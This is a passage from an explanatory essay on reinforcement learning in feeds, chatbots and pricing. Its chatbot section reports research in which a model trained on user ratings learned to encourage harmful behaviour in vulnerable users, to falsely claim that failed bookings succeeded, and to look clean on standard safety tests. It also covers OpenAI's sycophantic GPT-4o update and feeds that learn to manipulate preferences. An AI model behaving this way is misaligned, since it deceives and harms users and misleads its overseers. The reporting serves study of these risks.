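The third feed had very few tweets to choose from, whereas a platform could search millions of posts for civil ones from the other side. Twitter's engagement ranking had also picked about half of those few tweets. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they had to consider every tweet, including ones they would normally have scrolled past. The study measured their feelings right after each tweet, so it doesn't show whether those feelings lasted.

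### Experiments that changed the ranking

Researchers have since changed what people see in their feeds, using browser extensions that reorder posts without the platform's help. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users before the 2024 US election. The researchers used a language model to check political posts for eight signs of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and flagged those with at least four. Flagged posts made up about 11% of the average feed.

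People whose extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed later felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. In a parallel experiment, people who saw extra flagged posts felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both effects were only just statistically significant. Time on X, likes and reposts didn't change significantly, though the study was too small to rule out a modest loss of engagement.

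Stray and colleagues ran a longer and broader test, from September 2024 to February 2025, on Facebook, Reddit and X. They compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives:

- moving up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity, compassion and reasoning;
- doing the same while moving down insults and outrage;
- replacing some political posts with ones likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats;
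- adding posts that contradict stereotypes of the two parties;
- adding news from 95 credible outlets with a range of political views.

Taken together, the five alternative rankings narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other by about 1.5 degrees. This result could be due to chance because the researchers tested ten main outcomes, but all five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction. The clearest reductions came from adding news and from moving insults down.

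The alternative rankings reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 22 seconds a day and on Reddit by 12 seconds, but increased it on X by 19 seconds, so X's own ranking wasn't the best available for keeping these people on the site. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences overall, mainly in the groups that got added news or posts that contradicted stereotypes. Adding news reduced hostility but made the feed less pleasant, so choosing whether to add it means deciding which matters more. The version that moved insults down had no significant effect on people's experiences, which makes it the most promising of the five.

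### What creators learn to make

Both experiments changed what a few thousand people saw, and the people who wrote the posts had no reason to notice. If a platform changed its ranking for everyone, creators would adapt. A creator who can write either of the two posts in the earlier example has a reason to write the one about parking charges.

After X released its code in January 2026, PiunikaWeb (2026) advised creators to write posts that start conversations instead of just winning agreement, to ask questions without giving away the answer, and to be "slightly contrarian". It also warned them that blocks and mutes would cut their reach. X's formula also discourages authors from flooding the feed, because their second post in it keeps only 62.5% of its score and their third about 44%.

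The effect of a weight on a creator's audience is hard to predict, even for someone who knows the formula. In 2023, Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, pointed out that this could increase their reach by a factor of less than two or more than four, because each tweet's reach depends on how users react and how the algorithm responds to them.

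Exploration also changes creators' incentives. In Google's experiment, the gap between the two arms kept widening, and Su and colleagues found that this was because creators in the exploring arm were making more videos that attracted an audience. They don't explain why, but perhaps new creators keep making videos when somebody watches their early work.

Stray and colleagues expect that a platform-wide change would reduce polarisation more than their experiment did, because politicians and journalists would start writing more constructive posts. That may be optimistic, because creators could also learn to write posts that a language model scores as compassionate or reasonable but that are neither, much as headline writers learn what gets clicks.

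### Controls, opt-outs and published code

The simplest control is a button that marks a post as unwelcome. Narayanan noted that Twitter's 2023 formula gave such feedback a high weight, so users could improve their feeds by spending a little time on it. But this is slow work, and Narayanan thought platforms should offer clearer controls. The Harvard Gazette quotes a 17-year-old who saw prom posts every time she refreshed her feed and wondered, "can I see something else?" A topic setting would probably help her more than a switch that turns off personalisation.

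The published weights show what a platform rewards, but the probabilities come from models trained on private data, so nobody outside X can use the code to find out why a particular user saw a particular post. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports similar complaints about the latest release of the code, which Elon Musk had presented as a victory for transparency.

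Some governments want users to be able to turn off personalised feeds. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations, and requires the largest ones to offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Australia has proposed legislation that would let people opt out of recommendation algorithms, partly to protect children. Sunstein goes further and proposes a legal right not to be manipulated, which would cover algorithms that exploit people's ignorance or their focus on the short term.

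An experiment on X suggests that opting out of the personalised feed may do less than supporters of opting out hope. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the personalised or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Before the experiment, 76% used the personalised feed, which is the default.

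People who switched from X's chronological feed to its personalised one became more engaged with the platform and more conservative on current issues. For example, 25% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Their party loyalties and feelings about the two parties didn't change measurably. Switching from the personalised feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on political attitudes.

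The researchers' explanation is that the personalised feed leads people to follow new accounts, which they keep following after they switch it off. Of the people who switched to the personalised feed, 11.7% ended up following conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. A chronological feed still contains posts that creators wrote to get promoted by the algorithm.

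The two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment, so part of the contrast may come from differences between the people. If the explanation is right, an opt-out would most help people who use it before they build up a list of accounts to follow. Regulators could require platforms to ask users which feed they want when they sign up, instead of leaving the choice in a settings menu. Existing users might also need an easy way to review the accounts they started following because of the algorithm.

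## Systems that can change what people want

X's personalised feed seems to have changed whom people follow. An algorithm that ranks posts only for the next click is not rewarded for such a change, though it may cause one as a side effect. One that plans over many steps can be rewarded for it, because changing a user now may raise the rewards it collects later.

### Planning for a user who changes

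Suppose a feed shows each user one item at a time and chooses between plain and sensational content. Plain content always earns a reward of 1. The first sensational item earns only 0.8, but it gets the user used to the style, so every later sensational item earns 1.5. For simplicity, suppose also that one item is enough to change the user permanently.

A one-step learner compares 1 with 0.8 and stays with plain content. A planner compares the discounted totals, and switches if

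$$0.8 + \frac{1.5\gamma}{1-\gamma} > \frac{1}{1-\gamma}, \quad \text{that is, if } \gamma > \tfrac{2}{7} \approx 0.29.$$

At a discount factor of 0.9, plain content is worth 10 in total and sensational content 14.3. But the system switches to sensational content even at a factor of 0.29, when the item after next counts for only 8% as much as the present one.

Adding up whole futures like this becomes impossible when there are many states and actions. The *Bellman equation* avoids it by splitting the value of an action into the reward it brings now and the discounted value of the best action afterwards:

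$$q_*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a'} q_*(S_{t+1}, a') \mid S_t = s,\ A_t = a\right].$$

In the example, the state is whether the user is new to sensational content or used to it. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the four values are as follows.

| User | Plain content | Sensational content |
|---|---|---|
| New to it | 1 + 0.9 × 14.3 = 13.87 | 0.8 + 0.9 × 15 = 14.3 |
| Used to it | 1 + 0.9 × 15 = 14.5 | 1.5 + 0.9 × 15 = 15 |

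The 13.87 is the value of showing plain content once and switching on the next item. Even a short delay costs the planner something.

### Q-learning and policy gradients

The designers of a real feed don't know these rewards, or how users change. *Q-learning* estimates the values from experience. After each action, it moves its estimate $Q(s,a)$ part of the way towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best-looking next action:

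$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right].$$

Suppose every estimate starts at zero and the learning rate $\eta$ is 1, so each new result replaces the old estimate. The first sensational item shown to a new user gets an estimate of 0.8, and the same user's second sensational item gets 1.5. When another new user sees a sensational item, its estimate becomes 0.8 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.15, because it now includes part of the later reward. With enough repetition it reaches 14.3. The algorithm only needs to explore enough to find actions that lead to states with higher later rewards, and to record that they do, using a rule that doesn't refer to taste or persuasion.

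*Policy gradient* methods adjust the policy directly, without first estimating the value of every action. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, use the best-known one, REINFORCE, to recommend music. If $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers and $G_t$ for the discounted return after step $t$, the total return rises fastest in the direction

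$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

The algorithm makes each action it took more likely, in proportion to the return that followed. Suppose the feed shows new users plain or sensational content with equal probability, and always shows sensational content to users who are used to it. Starting with a sensational item returns 14.3, and starting with a plain one returns about 13.5 on average. The algorithm reinforces both choices, but it reinforces sensational content more, so the share of sensational content grows.

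Companies usually train new systems on logs from an older one, which distorts the result unless they correct for it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a simulation with ten items worth 1 to 10 points, in which the older system showed the worst items most often. The learner found the best item when a correction was applied, but came to favour the middling items without one.

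The correction is the inverse-probability weighting used in adaptive experiments, except that the ratios for each choice in a session are multiplied together. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten choices, that session gets a weight of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Matveev and colleagues therefore limit how many ratios they multiply, which adds some bias but makes learning steadier.

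### Incentive, ability and side effect

A system has an *incentive* to influence users if changing them would raise its reward. It has the *ability* to do so if its choices change people and its algorithm can discover which choices have that effect. Influence can also be a *side effect*, when what people see changes them but the algorithm didn't choose it for that reason.

A one-step learner can have this side effect in the example. If it explores with a probability of 0.1, each item shown to a new user has a 5% chance of being sensational. After 14 items, about half of the users have seen a sensational item and grown used to it. The learner now gets 1.5 points from showing these users sensational content and 1 point from showing them plain content, so it mostly shows them sensational content. Given enough time, nearly all its users grow used to sensational content, as they would under the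 planner. Only the planner, however, gives up 0.2 points on the first item in order to change the user.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive *hidden* if it exists but doesn't affect what an algorithm learns. They warn that a harmless-looking change to the training method can reveal it. They test for this with a game in which cooperating loses half a point now and adds one point in the next round. An algorithm that optimizes only the present round's score should never cooperate.

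Ordinary one-step learners passed the test. The next experiments added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With this method and a large population, the learners often cooperated, although each one still learned only from its immediate reward. Learners that happened to cooperate scored higher, so population-based training kept them. A company that tries several one-step feeds and keeps the one with the best retention does something similar and could select for influence on users without anyone intending it.

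One-step Q-learning also failed without any outer process in three of five runs, cooperating 80–90% of the time. Its input didn't include its own previous choice, and most of its data on cooperating came from rounds that followed earlier cooperation, which made cooperating look better than it was. A feed without data on which users are used to sensational content could make the same mistake.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news feed in which seeing an article always increases interest in its topic. With population-based training, the feed's predictions became accurate sooner, but users' interests shifted faster and further. Moving the learners between groups of users, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, largely solved the problem in the simple tests but not in the news feed.

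Keeping a system short-sighted doesn't remove every harmful incentive either. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give clickbait as an example. It earns more immediately but makes users distrust later recommendations, so a one-step system shows it and a planner may not. Suppose clickbait earns 1.2 once, and everything the feed shows that user afterwards earns 0.7. A planner then avoids clickbait only if its discount rate is above 0.4. But it avoids the sensational content in the earlier example only if that rate is below 0.29, so no discount rate makes it avoid both.

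### Simulated feeds that learn to polarise

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use the term *user tampering* for a feed that manipulates people's opinions to increase long-term engagement. Tampering is *learnable* when the system has both the ability and an incentive to influence users' opinions. The system *exploits* tampering when it makes a recommendation that the same training wouldn't have produced if recommendations didn't affect opinions. This definition excludes side effects, but nobody can apply it directly to a real feed, because that would require users whose opinions never respond to what they see.

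One experiment tested the idea with Q-learning and five simulated users, who each received 30 recommendations from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. The strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking a centrist or right-wing one. Seeing articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance.

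For left-wing users, the resulting policy spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying their views, showed them mostly right-wing articles in the second quarter, and then switched to left-wing articles. Right-wing users got the reverse. Each right-wing article shown to the strongly left-wing user loses about 0.3 clicks, but full polarisation adds 0.35 clicks to every later left-wing article. The centrist user's opinions didn't respond to recommendations, and the policy showed that user centrist articles.

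A much cruder policy collected similar rewards. It chose sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then stuck to the one with the best record. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that a feed can do well without exploiting tampering. But about three of those ten random articles would have come from the opposing side, so the crude policy also polarised its users somewhat. The simulation shows that Q-learning can find and use such an effect when it exists, but not that real users respond this way, because the researchers wrote the response into the model.

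In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose a way to predict, before launch, how a new recommender would change users' preferences. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose, and use it to simulate those changes. They score the recommendations by users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations.

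| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Multi-step | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Multi-step, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The first column shows engagement as a platform would see it, and multi-step learning looks like a clear improvement by that measure. But its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial preferences. The third recommender did well in the last two columns because the researchers included those scores in its reward. Its engagement was 30% lower than that of the ordinary multi-step version. Carroll and colleagues consider this a small reduction, but a company might disagree.

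These users were simulated too, and the researchers chose a setting in which some preferences made people more predictable and therefore easier to engage.

### Earlier or later preferences

If a feed has changed someone's preferences, whether it served that person well depends on which preferences count. Suppose the rewards in the first example measure how much users value each item, and that a user with their original taste would have kept valuing every sensational item at 0.8. With a discount rate of 0.9, the totals are as follows.

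| Judged by | Always plain | Always sensational |
|---|---|---|
| Original taste | 10 | 8 |
| Taste at each moment | 10 | 14.3 |
| Later taste | 10 | 15 |

A feed rewarded for engagement uses the middle row, because it records each click when it happens. Carroll and colleagues describe a user called Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. The system loses 100 points for the first one it shows him and gains 100 for each later one. Over three or more steps, the system maximises Bob's total satisfaction, judged at each step by what he wants then, by converting him.

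Using Bob's original preferences prevents this but causes other problems. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, it will keep him one, and may pull him back if he starts to change his mind. Following original preferences can also lead to changes the person later regrets. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his original preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

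Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. The table shows them applied to a new user of the feed, assuming the user would see only plain content without the system.

| Objective | Choice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences at each moment | Sensational | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final preferences | Sensational | Ignores any earlier objection |
| Initial preferences | Plain | Can lock people into old preferences |
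| Preferences people would have had without the system | Plain | Gives up on helping people improve on them |
| Preferences at each moment, with no influence allowed | Plain | May permit almost nothing |
| Preferences at the next step only | Plain | Still allows clickbait |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose it |
| At least as good as no system by every set of preferences | Plain | May permit only doing nothing |

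The answer in most rows is "plain", but that depends on what the two options represent. Suppose they are pop songs and jazz, and jazz takes some getting used to. Even with identical numbers, many people would be glad that a service had helped them acquire the taste. Carroll and colleagues also note that influence is the main purpose of some systems, such as tutors and therapy chatbots.

How preferences change also matters. In the Harvard Gazette, Sunstein defines manipulation as influence that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. By that definition, a feed that relies on someone being too tired to stop scrolling is manipulative, while a friend who explains why a record is good is not. Both could produce the same preferences, so a reward that depends only on preferences before and after the change would be the same in both cases.

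I don't expect a single formula to settle this, and neither do Carroll and colleagues. They hope for systems with acceptable trade-offs rather than a final definition of the best system.

### Feeds that plan over many steps

Several large companies have tried multi-step learning. *Reinforcement Learning for Recommendations and Search* (Yan, 2021) describes a YouTube recommender that used REINFORCE to choose the next video based on a user's history. It mostly recommended the videos it rated most likely to suit the user and drew the rest at random from other strong candidates, because completely random videos could have been inappropriate. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube looked at longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, so planning ahead was at first partly meant to protect users.

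Yan also describes a Microsoft news recommender that used Q-learning and added a reward when users came back. That reward had a weight of only 0.05, so immediate clicks still dominated.

*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a system trained to shorten the time before users reopen the Chinese video app Kuaishou. Kuaishou's feed ranks videos by a weighted sum of predicted actions, as X's does, but the trained system sets the eight weights anew for each request. The app then shows the six videos with the highest scores.

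One part of the system, the *critic*, estimates future waiting times with a version of the Bellman equation. Another, the *actor*, adjusts the weights to reduce them. The system uses a discount factor of 0.95 per visit, so the wait after the tenth visit from now counts for about 60% as much as the next one. Waiting times become known only hours or days later, and learning from them alone is inefficient, so the system also rewards watch time and interactions, which it can measure immediately.

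In a live test lasting more than 100 days, people opened the app 0.45% more often than under an older trial-and-error method for setting the weights, and daily users rose by 0.2%. Kuaishou then launched the system fully. The live test doesn't separate the effect of planning ahead from that of the other changes. A simulation isolated this effect and found that planning beyond the next visit cut the average wait from 2.00 days to 1.96. Neither result shows whether users came back because they were satisfied or because they had formed a habit.

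Matveev and colleagues, at the Russian company VK, argue that two recent deployments of reinforcement learning, OneRec and OxygenREC, learn to match a model of immediate preferences rather than planning far ahead. Their own music recommender plans over a listening session. It earns 1 point when a user likes a track and up to 0.1 when the user listens to the whole track. They tested it only on recorded data, where its estimated rewards per session were higher than those of standard methods.

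A short-sighted learner can also gain from influencing users if the company changes what counts as the reward. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a method that rewards recommendations for later engagement. It reports gains in time spent and in the number of active users from live tests on 1.5% of Pinterest's home feed traffic over three to four weeks. If the feed in the first example credited each item with everything that followed, a simple bandit would learn that a first sensational item is worth 14.3. To find out whether a feed can gain from changing its users, auditors should therefore check what its reward includes as well as which algorithm it uses.

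### Evidence from real users

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had measured how much harmful or manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. The best evidence since then comes from experiments on ranking in general. X's personalised feed seems to have influenced some political opinions, but the effect was much weaker than Bob's conversion. None of the feed experiments described earlier compared a multi-step system with a one-step one while tracking users' preferences, so they can't show that planning ahead makes the shifts larger.

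Research on how people respond to opposing views is also mixed. Kasirzadeh and Evans based their simulation on studies in which heavy exposure to the other side's content made people more polarised. But when Stray and colleagues added news from across the political spectrum to people's feeds, hostility between the parties seemed to fall slightly. If that is how most people respond, the simulated strategy wouldn't work in a real feed.

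Interviews with teenagers in the Harvard Gazette are also mixed. The 17-year-old whose feed was full of prom posts didn't think they had changed how she felt about prom. A 16-year-old said that posts about marrying at 18 and having children by 20 made this seem like how life was "supposed to be". People may not notice when their tastes change, so such accounts are weak evidence either way.

The 0.45% rise in how often Kuaishou users opened the app is consistent with planning ahead having a modest influence on what they wanted. A much larger influence might have produced a larger rise. But preferences could also change a great deal without affecting the number of visits, for example if people moved from one kind of video to another. A platform could test this by randomly assigning users to one-step and multi-step feeds for several months, then comparing what both groups choose from the same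 neutral selection of content.

### Chatbots trained on approval

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train chatbots. The chatbot writes several answers to a prompt, a reward signal rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. When the signal is users' approval, telling people what they want to hear can raise it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses the term *sycophancy* for AI models that single-mindedly pursue human approval, especially with flattering or overly agreeable answers.

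In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In some conversations, users talked about a personal problem, such as a temptation to take drugs. In others, they asked for advice on a risky choice, discussed politics or tried to book a trip.

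When all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, the chatbot learned it within a few rounds of training. It encouraged drug use and theft, and agreed with extreme political views. When a booking failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error and gave better ratings when they weren't told about it.

The researchers then made only 2% of users in the personal-problem conversations easy to exploit, giving them background descriptions that suggested they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The other 98% gave sensible ratings. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. This raises the average rating more than treating everyone alike, and it is hard to detect. A random check of 50 conversations would have a 36% chance of including no vulnerable users. The trained model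 also scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

Safeguards only partly helped. Mixing in safety examples, even as three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

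Each conversation had only one or two turns, so the chatbot wasn't planning over many steps. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became too unstable to increase the harm. Their experiment is therefore closer to the clickbait example, in which influence is rewarded almost immediately. The users were all simulated, and in some settings they were unrealistically easy to exploit. The 2% finding is the most worrying, because it requires only that a few real people reward harmful answers and that the chatbot can recognise those people.

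### OpenAI's flattering update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, the company had noticed a problem and changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

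OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the causes in unusual detail. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company called this an early assessment and didn't publish a test that removed the changes one at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

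OpenAI's checks before release mostly favoured the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. The live test couldn't have provided an independent check, because it also measured approval, including thumbs-up ratings, and people who enjoy flattery would rate the model highly in both places.

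OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, thought the problem went deeper. In a comment quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, he called any use of thumbs-up data risky because people don't understand all the ways it can go wrong. That may be too strict, since users often give a thumbs-down to a real mistake. A company could use the ratings to find bad answers for people to review without rewarding the model for approval.

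In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help with flattery that users soon tire of, just as a longer horizon helps with clickbait. It wouldn't help with users who come to depend on the flattery, because their long-term ratings would be high too. Asking former users, or people who have taken a break from the chatbot, might reveal some of this dependence.

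OpenAI also planned to let people choose among several personalities and give real-time feedback that would directly influence their conversations. That gives users more control, but also gives the system more information about what each person will reward. OpenAI had already seen ChatGPT's memory of a user make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly. Williams and colleagues warn that feedback could train a model to behave harmfully only towards users with a particular profile, perhaps without those users realising they had taught it to. A safety test that uses a blank profile would miss this behaviour.

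## Prices set by learning algorithms

A feed algorithm gets its reward when people click or watch, and a chatbot when they approve of its answers. A pricing algorithm can increase its reward just by charging people more for the same thing, so the reward can come directly at the customer's expense.

### Each price as an arm

To run a price bandit, a shop draws up a list of prices and treats each one as an arm. The reward is the price if the visitor buys and 0 otherwise, so an arm's average reward is the price multiplied by the chance of a purchase. (If each sale costs the shop something, it should subtract that cost from the price.)

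Suppose a website sells an online course that costs nothing to supply to one more person. At $10, 50% of visitors buy it, and at $14, 40% do. Average revenue per visitor is $5 at the lower price and $5.60 at the higher one, so a bandit will settle on $14.

For every 1,000 visitors, the seller then earns $600 more. The 400 people who still buy the course pay an extra $1,600 in total. Another 100 people go without a course that was worth between $10 and $14 to them, and together they lose roughly $200 in value. Customers therefore lose about three times as much as the seller gains.

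Regret is also measured from the seller's point of view. Each visitor who sees the $10 price adds 60 cents to the algorithm's regret, although that visitor is better off than one who sees $14. *Dynamic Online Pricing with Incomplete Information Using Multiarmed Bandit Experiments* recommends bandits over evenly split price tests because those tests show many customers "suboptimal prices", though some of those prices are suboptimal only for the seller.

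### Different prices for different people

A contextual bandit can learn a separate price for each kind of visitor. Say half of the 1,000 visitors are students and half have jobs. The table adds a $6 price, at which 60% of students would buy.

| Prices | Workers who buy | Students who buy | All buyers | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 for everyone | 350 | 150 | 500 | $5,000 |
| $14 for everyone | 325 | 75 | 400 | $5,600 |
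| $14 for workers, $10 for students | 325 | 150 | 475 | $6,050 |
| $14 for workers, $6 for students | 325 | 300 | 625 | $6,350 |

The bandit would choose the last row. Compared with charging everyone $14, this makes nobody worse off, and 225 more students get the course. Compared with charging everyone $10, workers lose and students gain. Whether personal prices hurt workers therefore depends on what single price the seller would otherwise have charged.

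Charging some people less can do a lot of good when the product is something like a vaccine. *Fairness, Welfare, and Equity in Personalized Pricing* (Kallus, 2020) shows how personalised prices can widen access and make better use of a budget, using the examples of subsidies for an elective vaccine and interest rates on very small loans. But *Personalised Pricing* (2025) warns that the more finely a seller divides its customers, the more value generally moves from them to the seller. A seller that knew the most each customer would pay could charge exactly that.

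People charged a high price also can't always easily afford it. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, reports a whistleblower's claim that a ride-hailing app charged people more when their phone batteries were low. These customers would pay more because they might have no other way to get home.

### Personal prices at ZipRecruiter

*Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2022) tested personal prices with ZipRecruiter, a website where employers pay a monthly fee to find job applicants. In September 2015, about 7,900 small employers were each shown one of ten prices, chosen at random, from $19 to $399. Raising the price from the usual $99 to $199 cut the share who subscribed by only a quarter, from 24% to 18%.

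The researchers used these results to estimate how each employer would respond to price, based on its registration answers, such as its location, job type and benefits offered. Their model recommended prices from $126 to $6,292, but managers refused to go above $499. A second randomised test compared the capped personalised prices with two fixed prices.

| Price | Employers | Subscribed | Revenue per employer |
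|---|---|---|---|
| $99 | 1,360 | 23% | $22.57 |
| $249 | 1,430 | 15% | $37.79 |
| Personal, up to $499 | 2,485 | 15% | $41.59 |

The evidence that personal prices earned more than $249 is moderate (p = 0.069). Both clearly beat $99.

Dubé and Misra estimated *consumer surplus*, the difference between the most a buyer would pay and the actual price. They compared uncapped personal prices with $327, the most profitable single price according to their model. About 63% of employers would pay less than $327, but total surplus would fall by 25% because the others would lose so much. With the $499 cap, it would fall by only 2%. The employers who gained tended to be smaller, and the geometric mean of surplus, the measure behind Nash welfare, was about 1% higher even under uncapped personal prices than at $327.

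However, no employer had ever paid $327 as a standard price. Nobody in the second test got a personal price below ZipRecruiter's old price of $99, so no one gained compared with that price. The company raised its standard price to $249 soon after the first test and kept it there for years. This increase, which was not personalised, was probably the biggest effect of the research for most small employers.

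Considering longer-term profits when setting prices would have protected buyers only slightly. Higher prices also made subscribers somewhat more likely to leave, and a simple calculation that accounted for this lowered the most profitable single price from $327 to $261. Limiting the data used to set prices might not help either, since buyers sometimes ended up even worse off when Dubé and Misra simulated bans on using certain facts about employers.

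Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* found a similar split between winners and losers in ride-hailing. Personalized prices would make 62.5% of riders better off than a uniform pricing rule would, but reduce riders' total surplus by 2–3%. The platform's profits would rise by about 8%.

### Why a price cut may not pay

Competition normally limits how much a seller can charge. Suppose two websites sell similar courses and set their prices each morning. Each earns $700 a day if both charge $14, and $500 if both charge $10. If one charges $10 and the other charges $14, the cheaper site earns $800 and the other earns $300. On any single day, $10 is the better choice whatever the rival does, so that is the competitive price.

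Now suppose the rival responds to a price cut by charging $10 the next day, and then both return to $14. Cutting the price gains the seller $100 today and loses $200 tomorrow. A seller who values a dollar tomorrow at more than 50 cents today would keep charging $14. Economists call it *tacit collusion* when firms keep prices high in this way without an agreement.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether Q-learning programs could discover such strategies for themselves. Two programs each chose among 15 prices. The state was the pair of prices from the previous round, and each program's reward was its own profit. The programs didn't communicate and started with no knowledge of the market. The researchers measured the result by

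$$\Delta = \frac{\text{average profit} - \text{competitive profit}}{\text{monopoly profit} - \text{competitive profit}},$$

which is 0 under full competition and 1 if the programs do as well as a single company that owns both sellers. It ranged from 0.70 to 0.90, depending on how quickly the programs learned and how much they explored. If $14 is the monopoly price for the two websites, a value of 0.85 means that each earns $670 a day. With three firms Δ was 0.64, and with four it was 0.56.

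Once the prices had settled, the researchers forced one program to undercut the other for one round. The other cut its price in the next round, and prices usually took five to seven rounds to recover. In more than 95% of cases, the program that undercut lost money overall. When the programs gave future profits little weight, or couldn't remember past prices, they came much closer to competing. That suggests the high prices depended largely on the threat of punishment.

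### Collusion or failed exploration

In one typical setting, the programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle. That is 97 years at one price change an hour, or 19 months at one a minute. Calvano and colleagues call the time scale an open issue, though they note that prices start rising much earlier.

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) criticized this, among other things, in *Artificial Collusion*. The journal version concludes that Q-learning can find collusive strategies only on time scales irrelevant to the firm's objective. It also objects that the simulated competitors are committed to using the same algorithm.

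Others argue that some high prices come from poor exploration. Suppose the two websites happen to change their prices together. Each earns $700 on days when both charge $14 and $500 on days when both charge $10, and never learns that it could earn $800 by cutting its price alone. Both stay at $14, though neither threatens the other. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found that imperfect exploration could explain seemingly collusive behaviour among algorithms that operate batteries. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which Q-learning programs that explored enough showed no collusion.

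In *Algorithmic Collusion* (2023), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues accept that prices can end up high even where real collusion is impossible, and examine how the amount and type of exploration determine whether high prices are collusive. The distinction affects how long high prices might last, because a company has a reason to replace software that is missing an easy profit, but not if a rival would punish it for cutting prices.

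Prices may rise above competitive levels even when no firm's software is designed to punish rivals for undercutting it. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) shows that near-monopoly prices can arise when one firm uses a standard learning algorithm with low regret and the other maximises its own revenue. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) finds high prices with much simpler software, which estimates demand using a flawed model and then picks the best price according to that model.

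### Evidence from real markets

Calvano and colleagues cite a 2015 sample of more than 1,600 best-selling Amazon products in which over a third of vendors automated their prices. But there is no evidence that Q-learning is common in real pricing, so simulations that use it are a weak guide to how much customers overpay.

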